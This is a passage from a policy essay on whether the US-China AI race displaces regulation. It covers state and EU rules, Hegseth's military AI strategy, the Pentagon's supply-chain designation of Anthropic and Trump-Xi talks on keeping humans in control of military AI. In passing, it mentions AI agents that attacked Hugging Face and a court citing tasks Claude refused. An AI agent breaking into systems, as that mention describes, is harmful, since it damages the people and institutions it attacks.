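Republican lawmakers have some reason to cooperate. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The exit poll doesn't separate fear of dangerous AI from dislike of nearby data centres, and neither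 result shows how much delay people would accept.

Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These could slow American developers more than the state safety laws do, because developers need data centres to train models, while publishing a safety framework does not restrict training. Many of the objections to data centres concern electricity and water, so the restrictions could slow AI development without making it safer.

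Some incoming Democrats want much more than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House. Trump is unlikely to sign a pause, so his response to a modest bill with audits like those in the accord would be more informative. If he cited China as a reason to veto audits that the companies had already promised, that would be strong evidence that the race argument had displaced a rule.

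### Europe's delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and postponed part of it in 2026 through an amending law called the Omnibus. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. Makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, a year longer than before.

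The EU kept its rules for the most capable models in force. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU also kept its bans on practices such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse as a result.

The European Commission gave mainly practical reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and some member countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Rivalry was also part of the background, since the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation. That worry may have made a delay more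 attractive, but companies still couldn't follow unfinished standards.

### How much the race explains

Colorado and the EU retreated on rules about how organisations use AI. But the EU kept its rules for frontier developers, and American states added more of them. If fear of losing a race to AGI had driven these choices, one would expect lawmakers to have relaxed the frontier rules and kept the rules on use, since a rule about hiring software hardly affects who builds AGI first.

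The adoption race fits the pattern better, but ordinary compliance costs fit it just as well. A law on hiring software affects thousands of employers, who can complain to their representatives. SB 53 affects a handful of very rich developers, and one of them, Anthropic, endorsed it.

The race argument explains more of what the White House has done. Trump removed Biden's reporting requirement, and his officials opposed a Utah bill that required little more than safety plans and incident reports. He has cited the race to justify a campaign against state AI laws in general. But the race is only one of several motives. He also dislikes Biden's policies, objects to what he sees as ideological bias, and has close ties to technology companies.

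It is harder to say what the argument prevented. The United States has no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models before release, but it had none before 2025 either, and Congress is slow to regulate most technologies. The bans on release in California's and New York's original bills are probably the most important rules American lawmakers gave up. Opponents of California's bill, SB 1047, warned that it would help China, but the governor gave a different reason for vetoing it.

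## Military AI and the limits discussed by Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has struggled to get Congress and the states to give up AI rules. It has more freedom to change the military's rules, because the president and the defense secretary write many of them. The term "arms race" also fits military AI best, so if competition pushes rules aside anywhere, it should be visible here.

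Speed is displacing rules in military AI to some extent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has put speed ahead of several kinds of checks, citing the race with China. But a Senate committee has tried to write limits on autonomous weapons into law, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have talked about keeping people in charge of military AI. So far the two leaders have produced a few sentences, with no way to check whether either side keeps to them.

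### Speed as an order

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, adopted an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and concluded from this that the department must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth also ordered that the armed forces have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing and certification among the barriers to AI, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing, and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of his seven priority projects would use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and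 attacking it.

Hegseth has made one of the plainest official statements that the race justifies taking more risk. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) asked for better testing, but Hegseth mentions testing mainly as a source of delay. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

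Some of those policies probably should be dropped, since an office that delays a request for data doesn't make anyone safer. Hegseth also never names China in the strategy, only "adversaries", and an official who dislikes bureaucracy would want less of it even without a race. A list of the requirements his board has waived would show how many were paperwork and how many were safety checks.

The department's budget is better evidence than its slogans. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the department's 2027 request would cut by two-thirds the budget of its independent office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The cut may have been meant to save money, but it would leave fewer people to test a growing number of systems.

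The number is likely to grow quickly. On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, a plan to create a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Army wants to speed up development of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles to field them by fiscal year 2028.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons require

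The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate", so an officer might satisfy the directive by approving a type of target for a whole afternoon rather than approving each attack.

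The directive is also only a policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it. The wording of Hegseth's strategy seems to give the Barrier Removal Board authority over it as well.

Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, so the new version was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline or what it changed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is a joint commentary by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for emerging technology under Joe Biden. In it, Horowitz thought an update made sense but that its value would depend on its contents.

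Trump's memorandum is less one-sided than Hegseth's strategy. It tells agencies to speed up the use of AI, but also to test it and make sure people can monitor and correct it. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, though he doubts everyone will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and specify in more detail what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses.

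The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, most of which follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also directs the department to "maximize uses" of the same technologies, so its supporters evidently think an army can have both rules and speed. The final defence bill was still unsettled in October, and a committee draft is not legally binding.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

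The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over two limits in the company's terms for military customers, which barred the use of its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy had required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. In February 2026 Anthropic refused his demand to drop the limits, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on reporting by Reuters and Al Jazeera.

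The military was already using Claude in classified systems, and reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. This label allows officials to stop contractors from using a company's products in government work. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

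The courts have split:

- In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.
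- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

In mid-November the second designation was therefore still in force.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The appeals court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused and Anthropic's worries about the "AI-first" strategy. They found that failed contract talks, not the company's public statements, had led to the designation. These details come from *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that openly criticizes the ruling.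 If its account is fair, a supplier can look like a security risk partly because it questions a policy of moving fast.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that an officer in battle needs to know the software will carry out lawful orders, and that nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide which lawful orders are acceptable. This was a practical worry, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and the department that wants to use the model also writes the policy on them. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, thinks Congress should set the limits.

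The race explains only part of this. A limit on use doesn't delay the delivery of a model, and the Pentagon denied its own soldiers some of the best models available when it expelled Anthropic. The dispute seems to be mostly about who controls the technology. Still, it shows another way a developer can lose a safeguard. Google chose to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons, whereas Anthropic kept its limits and its largest potential customer punished it.

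In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to write contracts that prevent a supplier from disabling a military system, or from changing it materially without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The government can reasonably insist that a supplier not be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle, but officials could use the same clause against a company that only wants to keep its model out of certain weapons.

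### What is known about China's armed forces

Far less is public about Chinese military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies can (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Hegseth has the same aim, so the two militaries appear to be in the same race on this point. But an aim is little evidence of how many systems work, or how much commanders let them do.

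Trump wrote in the June memorandum that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He gave no evidence there, though his intelligence agencies may have some.

In a December 2021 position paper, China's government called for human control of military AI. But in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, it had described lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban would cover very little. The description covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn and expand their abilities in ways people don't expect. It therefore excludes a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch.

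China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and outsiders know much more about its rules for companion chatbots than about its rules for armed drones. The army's internal orders could still be strict. The Communist Party guards its control over the armed forces closely, which gives it a reason not to let machines start a fight, though it may trust software more than junior officers.

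This secrecy encourages a security dilemma. An American planner who can't see any Chinese limits will tend to assume there are none. A Chinese planner can read Hegseth's statement that "speed wins" and has little reason to think the Americans will be careful.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

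On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for a similar commitment in 2021. The promise was easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war, but it was the first time the two leaders had named a military decision that AI should not make.

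When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed continuing the dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its misuse.

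The channel is for urgent messages about AI incidents. It could be useful if, for example, an agent like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese ministry. Officials in Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an American attack, and a quick message with technical records might persuade them otherwise. But a government that had ordered a real attack could send the same message. The channel would also fail if the other government didn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Two months after the September summit, the governments had still not settled the channel's details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

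Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his name for AI. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements. A day later he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

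Trump's two statements can be consistent, because a deal between the two leading powers isn't a global rule, and he may agree with Xi on limits that he would never accept from the United Nations. Any real guardrail is harder to reconcile with his refusal to "control" the technology.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, but his wording varied, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

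A promise that a person will take part in every decision would require navies to change the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. No general is known to want software to start a war, so a promise that covered only the decision to launch a major operation would change hardly anything.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In that sentence, Xinhua refers to AI in general and doesn't mention weapons or say that Trump agreed. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

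| Meeting | What came out of it | Where it is written down | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of complaints and concerns | No joint text | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's own summary | Letting AI make that decision |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Each government's own account | Unclear until both sides define an incident |
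| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People take part in military decisions, by Bessent's account; "joint guardrails", by Trump's | No written statement from the talks | Depends on what "major" means |

The record shows that rivalry doesn't rule out agreement. Bessent said the need for human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview defended chip restrictions and the American lead. But so far both leaders have made only promises that require them to give up little. The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time. The Reuters report lists tariffs as unfinished business for that meeting but doesn't mention a text on AI.

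### Why inspectors can count missiles but not autonomy

Cold War missile treaties dealt with large objects. A silo takes months to build, and a satellite can photograph it. Under the first SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. Later treaties added inspections on the ground, where inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one.

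Autonomy depends mostly on software, so two drones can look identical even if one waits for an operator's order and the other attacks by itself. An update could turn the first into the second after inspectors had left. The inspectors could ask to read the code, but they would then learn how the drone recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. Katzke and Futerman thought this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets was manageable for a superintelligence project. Drones are a harder case, because armies already use them widely and the forbidden kind looks like the permitted kind.

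It is also difficult to tell whether a person is really in control. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds for each and may approve nearly all of them. An inspector would find a person involved in every attack, although the machine had in effect made the decisions. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

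Both sides would also be more tempted to cheat in wartime. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the drone can continue its mission only if it can act without the operator's permission. Both sides would know this in advance and might keep the autonomous software ready.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to address part of the problem. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon, including the operator's order, and give an outside body a short code computed from each record. If someone later questioned an attack, inspectors could check the record against its code, and a mismatch would show that the record had been altered. Most of the data would stay secret. But a government could fake a record before computing its code, or refuse to show inspectors the record. The Senate committee's plan to make weapons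 record how they select targets would produce some of the necessary data for the United States.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more modest agreement in 2021, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the American and Soviet navies promised to stop harassing each other. Governments would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near foreign forces, for example by keeping their distance. Each side could check the other's behaviour with its own radar and cameras, without needing to see any code. The agreement would lower the risk of an accidental clash but wouldn't limit the use of autonomous weapons once a war had begun.

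A limit on frontier models would need other methods. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could then check whether a developer had described its training truthfully. This is conceivable because frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips. The method wouldn't help much with drones, because the software that guides a weapon can be small enough to run on the weapon itself.

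### What a text would need

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work. To count as a limit, it would have to forbid something that at least one of the two armed forces might otherwise do, and each side would need some way of noticing a breach. A text that did this would probably contain most of the following:

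- **The same words in both languages.** Both governments would publish them, so that neither could later rely on its own summary.
- **A definition of the weapons and decisions it covers.** Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even within the American debate.
- **A description of what the person must do.** It could require an officer to approve each target, or only an area and a period of time. It should also say how much information and time the officer needs.
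- **A list of exceptions.** Both navies will want to keep automatic defences against missiles, and a vague exception for self-defence could swallow the rule.
- **Records and a deadline for answering questions.** After a suspicious attack, each side would have to show who had approved it. The September channel could carry the request.
- **A stated response to a breach.** The other side might suspend its own promises, for instance. Without this, a government that found a violation could only complain.

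Nuclear weapons are the easiest place to start, because both countries made a promise about them in Lima and have strong reasons of their own to keep it. The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would still allow a president to order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, since the president would have made the decision. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A rule that covered warning systems and targeting would restrict both armed forces more but be harder to check.

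One test of any text that Washington and Beijing publish on conventional weapons is whether it changes the US Army's plan to field autonomous artillery in fiscal year 2028. If the Army proceeds as planned, the text will have limited very little on the American side. American officials would want evidence that Chinese commanders had accepted similar limits if the Army had to add an operator, slow the weapon down or not deploy it.
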